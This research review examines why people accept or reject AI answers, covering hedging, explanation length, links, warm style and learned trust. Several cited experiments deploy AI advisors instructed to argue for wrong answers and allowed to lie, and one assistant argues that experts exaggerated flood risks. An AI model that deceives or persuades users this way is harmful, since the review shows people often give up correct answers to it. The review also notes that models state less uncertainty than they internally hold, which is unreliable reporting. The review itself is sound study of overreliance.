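Models may have better information about their accuracy than they express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that well-calibrated estimates of accuracy could be read from models' internal activity, but the confidence that the models stated was nearly unrelated to those estimates. The puzzle task shows a similar gap between what models report when asked and what they write unprompted. As the instructions became vaguer, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all reported more uncertainty when asked for it, but they hedged in fewer than 1% of their ordinary replies. Even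 GPT-5, which asked for clarification most often, did so for only about 17% of instructions when it saw the puzzle as an image. Someone who reads only the ordinary replies therefore learns less about the model's uncertainty than it could report.

### Do people who trust AI respond differently to hedges?

None of the experiments discussed here reports whether general trust in AI changes the effect of a hedge. Kim and colleagues measured trust in their search engine after the task, as a possible result of the hedges. Poelitz and colleagues also measured attitudes after the task, but they asked about participants' existing attitudes to AI, so their data might allow a first test.

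It would be useful to know whether hedging has more or less effect on people who generally trust AI, because either is plausible. Ana, who trusts AI, might ignore "I'm not sure" because she expects the answer to be right anyway. Hedges would then have the least effect on the people most likely to over-rely on AI. Or she might take the hedge seriously because she expects the system's stated uncertainty to be accurate, while Ben, who doubts all chatbots, rejects the answer with or without the hedge.

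The nearest evidence is from *Rel-A.I.*, in which people relied on an AI agent more for mathematics than for law. They relied on 90% of confident openings and 15% of hedged ones in mathematics, and on 83% and 7% in law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect machines to be good at calculation. If so, these higher expectations raised reliance by similar amounts for confident and hedged openings (about 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds), and a hedge had nearly the same effect whether people expected more or less of the agent. But this compares mathematics with law, and people with different attitudes to AI in general might not follow the same pattern.

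A proper test would measure general trust before the task and then vary the hedges at random, as Kim and colleagues did. It would need many more people than their groups of about 90, because it would be testing for an interaction between general trust and hedging.

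## Do fluency, length, reasons and sources make people accept an answer?

Reasons make people more likely to accept an AI answer, whether or not it is right. People also have more confidence in longer answers, though researchers have not fully separated the effect of length from that of the added facts and reasons. By contrast, links to good sources led people in one experiment to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Of the four features, fluency has the weakest direct evidence.

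Suppose the chatbot had told Ana only "The pen costs 10 cents". A developer could make that reply longer with filler ("This is a well-known puzzle, and many people enjoy it") or more detailed with a figure ("The notebook costs $1.00"), but neither would give her a reason to believe it. The reply she actually got included a subtraction, which did give her a reason, though a faulty one. The subtraction also made the reply longer and more detailed, so we can't tell whether the length, the detail or the reason persuaded her.

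### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is the ease a reader feels when taking in information. A chatbot's smooth grammar can raise it, as can clear lettering or having seen the same claim before.

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some were in colours that stood out against the white background, such as blue, and others were in fainter colours, such as yellow. The students judged the easily read statements true more often. The colour of a statement was unrelated to whether it was true, so ease of reading seems to have influenced their judgements, though the effect was small (about 0.13 standard deviations).

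In two online studies, Aktepe and Heck (2025, *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*) found that people read statements in high-contrast colours faster but were no more likely to judge them true. They combined their results with those of published studies and concluded that the effect of colour contrast on truth judgments may be less robust than researchers had thought.

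The evidence for repetition is much stronger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combines 182 studies with 31,184 people and estimates that repetition raises perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for publication bias. But fluency may not explain the whole effect, because *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* lists other processes that could contribute, including recognition and familiarity.

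People may treat fluency, the ease with which they process a statement, as a sign of truth because the two usually go together in their experience. In an experiment reported in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, participants went through a learning phase in which the fluent statements tended to be false. Afterwards, they were more likely to judge a statement true if it was harder to process. Fluency therefore seems to be a learned cue that people can learn to interpret differently.

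Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that language models have made fluency a much less valid cue. Polished prose used to take education and editing, so readers could treat it as a rough sign of competence. People can now produce it with almost no effort by using a language model, whether or not the content is true.

In one experiment, 81 people rated true and invented summaries. When they saw only the summaries, they gave the invented ones an average of 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. When a display showed how much verified evidence supported each summary, the true ones scored 4.15 points higher, but the researchers had made sure the display was always correct. In a separate test of an automatic version, the amount of evidence a web search found was no better than chance at separating true answers from false ones.

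The experiment shows that readers couldn't tell truth from invention by the text alone. To show that fluency misled them, the researchers would also need to test clumsier versions of the same summaries. Fluency also poorly explains why people accept some AI answers and reject others. If all of a chatbot's replies read equally well, their fluency might make Ana more likely to accept any of them, but it can't explain why she accepts one and rejects another.

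An early test found no sign that people rely more on a language model's prose than on other AI-selected text. In January 2024, 199 people answered three obscure questions with advice from either ChatGPT or the snippets that Google displays above its search results. They weren't told which they were reading, and the two groups followed the advice about equally often. But website snippets are usually fluent too, and with about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

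In the *Lost Before Translation* (2026) experiment, AI models repeatedly rewrote scientific texts. Readers found the final versions more credible than the originals, whether the original was hedged or assertive, but what they intended to do changed less. The rewriting also seems to have made hedged language more assertive, so the gain in credibility may come from confident wording as well as polish.

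### Length raises confidence but not discrimination

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length and confidence wording of AI explanations. They gave 179 people answers from three language models to exam or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and the rest with only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the statements alone had about 9.

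People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The data fit a difference 25 times better than no difference when comparing long explanations with short ones, and over 100 times better when comparing short explanations with none.

Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one as more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, both little better than guessing. The data favour no difference between the two by about four to one.

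As in the puzzle task with GPT-4.1, the models had better information than their text conveyed. A model assigns an internal probability to each answer. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. In a separate experiment, the corresponding figure for 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations was 59% to 60%.

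Steyvers and colleagues call the effect a length bias and suggest that people were reading shallowly. That may be true, but the explanations differed in more than length. The researchers got the short ones by telling the model to use as few words as possible, which can also remove facts and steps in the reasoning. Adding even a short explanation to a bare answer gives people a reason for it. People may therefore have responded to content that looked relevant, even though it didn't help them spot errors.

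Confidence in an answer is also different from acting on it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants then chose their own answers, and they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. That figure combines all the explanation styles, so it doesn't show whether length changed reliance. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

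This lack of knowledge limited the benefit of better cues. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed their data using only cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they didn't choose more right answers themselves.

### Reasons support right and wrong answers alike

Researchers had seen the same problem with earlier AI systems. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each group. The explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases for the reviews, and a short argument that one of the researchers had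 prepared for the logic questions.

On the beer reviews, people's accuracy was 82% without AI, 89% with the AI's recommendation and score, and 88% when an explanation was added. The explanations tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so they produced no clear gain. For the logic questions, the researchers prepared arguments of similar tone and length for every option. Readers therefore couldn't spot a wrong recommendation by a missing or unusually short argument and had to judge the argument itself.

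Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people reasons to doubt the AI's answer. When the AI's confidence was low, the display explained the AI's second choice as well as its first. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasons and sources make people accept an answer, using text from chatbots (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). Three of the researchers also ran the experiment on hedged medical answers. Each of 308 people answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta gave four right answers and four wrong ones. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones came with an explanation of up to 180 words, and half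 of each came with three links.

| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

People followed more wrong answers than right ones when the answers came without an explanation or links. This is probably because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often matched people's own guesses.

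Adding an explanation increased how often people followed right answers by 11 percentage points and wrong answers by 5, but chance could explain the difference between the two increases. People rated the justification for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. Explanations also made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When answers had no links, the share who would have asked one fell from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones.

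Every participant saw every kind of answer, so differences in general trust in AI can't explain the differences between the rows. But the experiment can't show which part of an explanation made people follow more answers, because answers with explanations were also longer and more detailed.

### Checking sources and noticing contradictions

Unlike explanations, links made people more selective about which answers they followed. With links alone, people followed right answers 6 points more often and wrong answers 10 points less often. This difference between right and wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance.

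The best combination of links and explanations depends on how accurate the AI is. At the rates in the table, if half its answers were right, people would be right 53% of the time with links alone and just under 52% with links and explanations. If 90% of its answers were right, people would be right 69% of the time with links alone and 74% with both, because explanations persuade people to accept more of the right answers. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time, so rejecting right answers would be a bigger problem than accepting wrong ones.

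Some participants used the links to check answers, and others treated the presence of links as a good sign in itself. Forty-five wrote that they had overruled Theta when the sources contradicted it, and 29 wrote that they had overruled it when it gave no sources.

Only 119 of the 308 people ever opened a link, and people opened links for about a quarter of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open any, and 19.5% when there were no links. Checking seems to help, but people chose whether to check, and those who did may have been more careful or already doubtful.

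The links in this experiment were real and relevant, and the pages they led to were mostly accurate. An invented or irrelevant source could have the opposite effect if readers took it as a sign of quality without opening it.

Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

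This suggests that people respond to more than the look of an explanation, since explanations with and without contradictions were both fluent and appeared to justify the answer. At least some participants read the content, and several pointed out the faulty arithmetic about Brazil. But the researchers did not assign contradictions at random. All of them came from three questions, which may have been easier to get right for other reasons. People also still followed most of the answers with contradictory explanations, even though the contradictions were visible.

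More text isn't always more persuasive either. In one of the conversation experiments by Jones and colleagues, the number of messages did not predict whether the advisor changed the participant's mind, although this measures the length of the conversation, not the length of each answer.

### Does style work by raising trust?

A friendly or familiar style might make people trust an assistant more and therefore follow it more. *Personalized to Persuade* reports a direct test of this idea with 407 people in the United Kingdom. They read about a fictional city planning to build flood barriers and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the project's risks. They decided again after talking to an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

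The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but its style varied at random. Warm versions praised participants' questions and added emojis, while tailored versions used analogies from each participant's work, studies or hobbies. Some participants got both styles, and others got neither. Participants rated the warm versions as warmer and the tailored ones as more personal.

Neither warmth nor tailoring significantly changed people's trust in the assistant's competence or their emotional trust in it, and neither had a detectable effect on their decisions. In every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget switched to rejecting it. On a standardised scale, the estimated direct effect on reliance was −0.04 for warmth (95% interval −0.20 to 0.12) and −0.01 for tailoring (−0.18 to 0.15). The estimated indirect effects through trust were also close to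 zero, at −0.01 for warmth and −0.03 for tailoring.

These results rule out a large effect on reliance but not a moderate one. Each version had roughly 70 people who had first approved the budget, so the margin of error on a difference between two versions is about 16 percentage points.

The styles did affect how far people's confidence in the experts fell, and the plain assistant lowered it most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each reduced the drop by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, while the assistant with both styles was about as persuasive as the plain one. Trust did not explain these effects either. This result is more informative than the one for reliance, where the styles had no detectable effect for trust to explain.

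Even in this experiment, other cues changed along with the intended ones. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and both styles made the text easier to read. After the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring on confidence in the experts were no longer statistically significant. The adjustment can't show which feature was responsible, because the style changes had themselves altered length and readability. Still, easier reading clearly didn't make the assistant more persuasive here, contrary to what a simple fluency account would predict.

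People who rated the assistant as more competent were more likely to follow it, but they gave these ratings after making their decision. People who said they knew more about AI rated its competence lower but were more likely to follow it, so reliance again did not match attitude.

The experiment's task had no right answer and no personal stakes, so it can't tell us whether warmth makes people accept errors. But the results do show that an assistant can change many decisions without being especially charming. Its arguments probably mattered more than its manner, though the experiment didn't test this by varying the arguments.

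### What people question in real conversations

Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations, where researchers had not chosen the cues or told people to make a decision, as they do in experiments. A language model classified what each user wrote after an answer. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these cases, and Biswas and Lin counted the rest as accepting.

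About 32% of answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The software that detected these appeals made many mistakes, but even after a rough correction they were about 16 times as common as web addresses. Whether an answer appealed to authority was almost unrelated to whether it included a web address the reader could check.

Users questioned hedged answers slightly more often. Compared with accepting, checking was 1.10 times as likely after a hedged answer as after an unhedged one, and challenging was 1.04 times as likely. In conversations about technical help, users checked hedged answers more but challenged them less. They may have taken the hedges as an invitation to ask for more information.

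When an answer included web addresses, users were 1.73 times as likely to check it and 1.86 times as likely to challenge it, relative to accepting it. This seems to be the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found for right answers. It doesn't show that links make people suspicious, because chatbots may include links more often on disputed topics or when a user has already asked for evidence. A link may also give the user material for an objection.

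The features of an answer predicted poorly what the user would do next, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.59, which is only slightly better.

Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. Differences between conversations accounted for about 21% of the variation in whether users questioned an answer, or 18% after adjustment for topic, model, answer length and other factors. These differences could partly reflect users' general trust in AI, but conversations also differ in how good the answers are and how much the user knows, and the users were not asked what they thought of AI.

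Chat logs can't show whether a user relied on an answer. Suppose Ben reads that the pen costs 10 cents, works out the right price on paper and asks the chatbot about something else. Biswas and Lin's method could count him as accepting the answer, although he rejected it. If he closes the window without replying, the exchange isn't in their data. The logs also don't record whether users opened links or looked elsewhere. Because the researchers didn't check which answers were right, they can't tell whether a user who questioned an answer was catching an error or doubting a good answer.

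### Which cues have researchers isolated?

The best-isolated cue is the colour of the text, because changing it leaves every word the same, but its effect on judgements of truth is doubtful. Links come next. Kim and colleagues could add them without rewriting the answer, though their experiment didn't separate the effect of seeing links from the effect of opening them. The other cues changed together with something else:

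| Cue | Where researchers studied it | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Steyvers and colleagues | Facts and steps in the reasoning |
| Reasons | Kim and colleagues | Length and detail |
| Warmth | *Personalized to Persuade* | Readability |
| Tailoring | *Personalized to Persuade* | Length and readability |
| Contradictions | Kim and colleagues | The question itself |

There is still good evidence that explanations make people more likely to accept an answer. A developer deciding whether to include explanations may not need to know whether their length or the reasons they give cause this effect, but a developer deciding whether to shorten them does. If length itself persuades people, cutting filler would reduce over-reliance without removing anything useful. If the reasons persuade people, shortening explanations would help only by leaving out some of the reasons, including those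 that let a careful reader find a mistake.

Researchers could separate the effect of length from the effect of reasons by giving people several versions of the same answer. For the pen puzzle, one version would state only the price. Another would add the faulty subtraction, and a third would add the same number of words of filler. If the subtraction and the filler raised acceptance equally, length would be the likely cause. A fourth version could add a check of the total, $1.10 plus 10 cents, which comes to $1.20 and contradicts the puzzle. If people rejected this version more often than the one with filler, they would be responding to the answer's content and not just its length.

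## How does experience with single answers become trust in a system?

People learn to trust or distrust a system by finding out whether its answers were right, and this learned trust affects how they treat its next answer. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI assistant's record changed how much people relied on it only if they were told which answers had been correct. Without that feedback, people followed an assistant that had always been wrong about as often as one that had always been right.

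### A model of learned trust

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, describe learned trust with a formula. Each person starts with some good and bad experience of automation in general, and every answer from the new system adds to one side or the other:

trust = (G + g × right answers) / (G + g × right answers + B + b × wrong answers)

G and B are the good and bad experience the person starts with, and g and b are how much each right or wrong answer counts. Trust ranges from 0 to 1.

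In an invented example, Ana starts with G = 8 and B = 2, so her trust is 0.8. Ben starts with G = 2 and B = 8, so his is 0.2. Every answer counts as 1 for both of them. If the chatbot's first answer is right, Ana's trust rises to 9/11, or 0.82. If it is wrong, her trust falls to 8/11, or 0.73. The error lowers her trust more than the success raises it, even though she weighs them equally, because she already expected a right answer. Ben's trust changes more after a right answer than after a wrong one.

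After 100 answers, 70 of them right, Ana's trust is 0.71 and Ben's is 0.65. Their general attitudes made a large difference to their first decision but make very little difference to the next one. Their trust changes only if they find out which answers were right. Otherwise the formula has no results to count, and their trust stays at 0.8 and 0.2.

### How much one answer changes trust

Yang and colleagues measured these changes in 75 people who tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose a picture, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again and learned whether their final choice was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. On average, correct recommendations raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, and wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. At those rates, an aid would have to be correct nearly three-quarters of the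 time to keep trust from falling.

A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when it did harm. When people had first chosen the right picture, trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one.

Participants' general trust in machines, which they rated before the task, also predicted their trust in the aid after the last round, as did the aid's reliability. Trust in the aid was about 13 points higher for every extra 10 percentage points of reliability, and about 4.5 points higher for every extra 10 points of general trust. But general trust had no detectable effect on how much trust in the aid changed after each recommendation. People with more general trust seem to have started with more trust in the aid and stayed somewhat higher, while experience changed everyone's trust in much the same way.

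In a robot experiment, participants' attitudes affected how they took an error. Optimistic participants accepted a single failure as normal, while pessimistic ones wanted to see the robot correct it (*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 2025).

People also draw broad conclusions from single errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system less accurate after it failed an easy task than after it failed a hard one. That makes sense if a system that fails at easy tasks will also fail at hard ones, but chatbots can be good at one task and poor at another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Ana might therefore stop trusting a chatbot's translations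 after seeing it fail the pen puzzle, even though the translations could be excellent.

Some apparent effects of experience are really differences between people or questions. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people revised their next judgement in 10.7% of cases when they had just seen the AI contradict something they felt sure of, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Adjusting for the person, the round, the AI's recommendation and the strength of the person's initial belief reduced the difference to under one percentage point, which chance could explain.

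Comparing general trust before a task with learned trust after it can mislead in a similar way. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people rated their trust in automation at 3.57 before using a chatbot and their trust in the chatbot at 3.85 afterwards. The researchers suggest that using the chatbot increased trust, but people may have trusted this chatbot more than automation in general from the start.

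### Misleading confidence scores

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* and found that cues in an answer can also affect learned trust. A simulated AI system answered 60 invented questions and displayed a confidence score with each answer. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then saw the result. For one group, the scores were a fairly good guide throughout. Another group saw five wrong answers in a row with high confidence scores, starting at the eleventh question, after which the scores were a good guide again.

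Over the final 20 questions, the second group still bet less, an average of 5.3 cents against 6.8 cents in the first group, although its judgements were by then almost as accurate (90% against 92%). A low bet could mean that people distrusted the system or that they doubted their own ability to read its scores. Five right answers with low confidence scores did less harm than five wrong ones with high scores.

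Experience can also change how people use a cue. *Learning to Trust* (2026) finds that feedback changes both a person's baseline trust in an AI and, separately, the weight they give its confidence signals. When the AI was underconfident, its right answers mainly changed baseline trust, while its wrong answers mainly changed the weight people gave to its confidence. Two people with equal general trust in AI could therefore interpret the same "I'm certain" differently because they have used different systems.

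### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Before people have experience with a system, they may have heard how accurate it is. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, 2019) tested how much such a claim matters once people can see the system's record. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. They made each prediction alone, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The researchers told some participants that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests, and gave others no accuracy figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions.

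People who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its prediction more often than those told lower figures. Halfway through, all participants learned their own score and the model's, which was 80%. After that, the stated accuracy explained 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched, down from 6.1%.

Participants generally followed the model more after seeing its score, even if they had been told to expect 95% accuracy. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model with themselves, since only 3.4% had done at least as well. In a second experiment, however, when the model had a stated accuracy of 90% but got only 55% right, even people it had outperformed did not clearly follow it more.

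A third experiment, with 1,042 people, gives the best evidence that a model's track record changes how much people rely on it. The researchers randomly assigned people to a model that got 55%, 80% or 100% of its first 20 predictions right. Everyone then saw the same 20 further predictions. People followed the model more if it had done better on the first 20, and neither the later predictions nor people's initial attitudes can explain that difference.

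In the first experiment, paying people 10 cents for each correct prediction had no detectable effect on how often they followed the model. In Shaw and Nave's payment experiment, people who received both payment and immediate feedback followed far fewer wrong answers. Given the first result, the feedback may have mattered more than the money, although the tasks were very different.

A system's record may also outweigh cues in its individual answers. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence in each prediction did.

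### Three types of people

Not everyone updates their trust as the formula predicts. Chung and Yang asked 130 people to keep a moving circle centred on a screen while an automated detector warned them of possible threats in drone photos. The detector was right between 62% and 70% of the time. After each of 100 rounds, participants learned whether it had been right and rated their trust in it. The researchers then sorted them into three groups:

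- Bayesian decision makers (91 people) had fairly high trust that changed much as the formula predicted. The name refers to Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence.
- Disbelievers (25 people) had low trust throughout.
- Oscillators (14 people) had trust that swung too widely for the formula to predict.

Disbelievers accepted the detector's answer without looking at the photos in 18% of rounds, compared with 42% for Bayesian decision makers. The disbelievers lost points on the circle task because of their extra checking, which did not clearly improve their detection of threats.

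Feedback doesn't always overcome a person's initial doubts. Disbelievers saw the detector succeed in about two-thirds of rounds, but their trust stayed low. In the formula fitted to disbelievers' ratings, one failure counted about 15 times as much as one success. Their distrust may still have been sensible, because earlier research suggests that automation less than 70% reliable can worsen performance.

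General attitudes only partly predicted which group a person would be in. Disbelievers had expected less of autonomous systems before the task, but a standard questionnaire on propensity to trust did not clearly separate the groups. A prediction method based on seven personal characteristics was right for 70% of a test sample. Guessing that everyone was a Bayesian decision maker would do about as well, because 70% of all participants were.

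The types may also be less distinct than their names suggest, because the sorting method divides people into groups even when they differ only by degree. Earlier studies by Yang and other colleagues found the same three types, but two other teams each found two. One team called them "followers" and "preservers", and the other called them "confident" and "skeptical".

### Conversations with and without feedback

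Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from how often an assistant was right in earlier conversations. Each participant discussed five questions, on subjects such as physics and probability, with an advisor after answering them alone. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The AI advisors were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and, in the fourth experiment, GPT-5. They were told to argue for an assigned answer and were allowed to lie.

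The table shows how often people adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation, depending on its record in the first four.

| Experiment | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
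| 4: AI, feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human, feedback | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because the researchers assigned feedback at random. Its rates are lower than those in the first two experiments because its last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. In the first two experiments, the last question was one of those the participant was least sure about.

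Without feedback, chance could easily explain the difference between 38% and 48%, because the groups had about 50 people each and its margin of error is about 20 percentage points. A good record could still have had a small benefit without feedback, but the record clearly mattered more with feedback.

Learning from experience how much to trust an advisor protected people from a bad advisor but not from a good advisor's mistake. In Experiment 3, the advisor's last answer was always wrong, and 67% of the people who had learned to trust the advisor gave up a right answer. Its good record had made them more willing to accept its answers but had not helped them recognise the error.

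In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a one-line hint in which an AI assistant named an answer. People adopted the assistant's final answer 17% of the time after a hint and 42% after a conversation. With feedback, a good record also increased adoption after hints (25% against 6%), and there was no clear evidence that this effect was smaller than for conversations. People may therefore have simply learned that the advisor's answers were a valid cue, without needing to build rapport with it.

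The results for human advisors don't fit this explanation as well, because a perfect record made little difference to how often people followed them. One reason may be the quality of their explanations. Even when they argued for the right answer, human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Another possibility is that people expect a machine's performance to be more consistent than a person's.

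Across all five conversations in Experiment 4, participants' final answers matched the AI advisor's 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. Both figures include conversations in which the advisor agreed with the participant's first answer. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their advisor was a human or an AI, but 94% of those who had talked to the AI identified it correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human's, so the difference could come from the AI's arguments and style as well as from trust in AI.

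### Does trust start high?

Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in AI advisors and lose it when they see errors, rather than starting out wary and gaining trust over time. In Experiment 4, people adopted the AI's answer 83% of the time when it disagreed with them in the first conversation. The rate was 90% after four right answers, an increase that chance could explain, and 55% after a mix of right and wrong answers. The formula predicts a similar pattern for anyone who starts with high trust, because an error then lowers trust by more than the little that a success adds.

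Trust may still have grown somewhat. About 80% of the answers behind the 83% starting rate were right, compared with half of those in the last conversation, and right answers are easier to argue for. A fairer comparison puts the starting rate at 74%, which makes the rise to 90% harder to attribute to chance. The evidence was weaker when the researchers used a broader set of first conversations.

A high starting rate is also different from high trust. In the feedback groups of Experiment 3, when the AI first disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 61% to 74% of the time after a conversation but only about 30% of the time after a bare hint. The hints were labelled as coming from an AI assistant, so people should have followed them more often if general trust in AI were the main reason for the high starting rate. The instructions called the assistant "experimental", which may have put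 some people off, but the AI's arguments probably explain much of the high starting rate.

### Noticing errors without learning from them

People who received no feedback still rejected many wrong answers. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the AI disagreed with them, they adopted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Yet those who had received only wrong answers were no less likely to follow the AI in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable, which in terms of the formula means that they never counted the answer as wrong.

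Even when people formed a lower opinion of the advisor, they didn't always rely on it less. In Experiment 2, people correctly judged that the advisor with a perfect record had made fewer errors than the others, but they followed all three advisors equally. In Experiment 1, people rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and still adopted its final answer 61% of the time. People who said they knew more about a subject were no harder to persuade, although those with a higher need for cognition were.

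*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots that give cybersecurity advice, also found that a bad experience doesn't always affect people's later trust. Some participants seemed to excuse bad advice from a chatbot they had come to trust. Others seemed to judge each answer afresh, and their trust rose and fell with the latest answer and the topic.

The first three experiments by Jones and colleagues tested students at one American university, and the fourth tested American adults recruited online. Nobody earned money for being right. Each person had only five short conversations in a single session, and most of the main tests used only the last one. People who use a chatbot for months might notice patterns they would miss in five conversations.

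More use will help only if people find out which answers were wrong. Ana can check the price of the pen by adding two numbers, but a chatbot's diet advice may take months to show results, and even then something else may have caused them. Until she gets such feedback, experience can't correct an overly favourable general attitude or her reliance on a misleading cue. If the chatbot writes "certainly" as often in wrong answers as in right ones, she can't discover this without knowing which answers were wrong.

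Ben's distrust could last for a different reason. He rarely asks the chatbot anything, so he seldom sees it succeed. If he rejects a correct answer and never checks it, he won't learn that the chatbot was right.

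## When general trust, cues and self-confidence are measured together, which explains most?

In the few studies that measure several influences together, general trust in AI explains at most a few per cent of the variation in how people respond to a single piece of advice, and the style of the advice can explain even less. People's confidence in their own ability is often a better predictor. Simply having an AI answer available also has a very large effect on whether people attempt a question they can't answer. These comparisons are rough because almost every study measures a different behaviour.

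### Shares of the variation

Researchers rarely report how much of the variation in following AI advice lies between people and how much between questions, but some give related figures. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), for example, 400 people chose a pension portfolio, received an AI recommendation and then made a final choice. The table lists the results alongside those of four studies from earlier sections.

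| Study | What people did | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| *Trustworthy FinAInce* | Said how willing they were to follow financial advice | 15% advice style, source label, type of decision and familiarity; 21% other differences between people |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Judged car prices correctly, with AI advice | 21% differences between cars; about 0% differences between people |
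| *Do People Follow AI Advice?* | Moved a pension choice towards AI advice | 4.5% the experimental treatments, attitudes to AI and other measured traits together |
| Mei and colleagues | Looked at an AI answer | 3% measured traits; 44% other differences between people and between statements |
| Biswas and Lin | Questioned a chatbot's answer | 21% differences between conversations |

None of these studies splits the variation in whether people follow an answer into shares for people, questions and everything else. The two 21% figures match only by coincidence, since the one for financial advice measures what people said they would do and the one for cars measures whether they were right.

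#### Financial advice

The financial advice study comes closest to comparing general trust with cues. Each of its 285 participants judged four pieces of advice on decisions such as whether to buy travel insurance. The researchers wrote three versions of each recommendation, in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner and an online community. They varied the source label separately, so a participant might read planner-style advice under an AI label.

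People were slightly more willing to follow advice in the planner's style than in the AI's, by 0.17 standard deviations. People one standard deviation higher in general trust in AI were 0.23 standard deviations more willing to follow advice. Trust therefore explains about 5% of the variance in willingness (0.23²), if it was unrelated to the other traits in the model. Style explains less than 1% (0.17² × 1/3 × 2/3), because the difference was small and only a third of the advice was in the planner's style. Familiarity with the kind of decision explained more than either, at about 10%.

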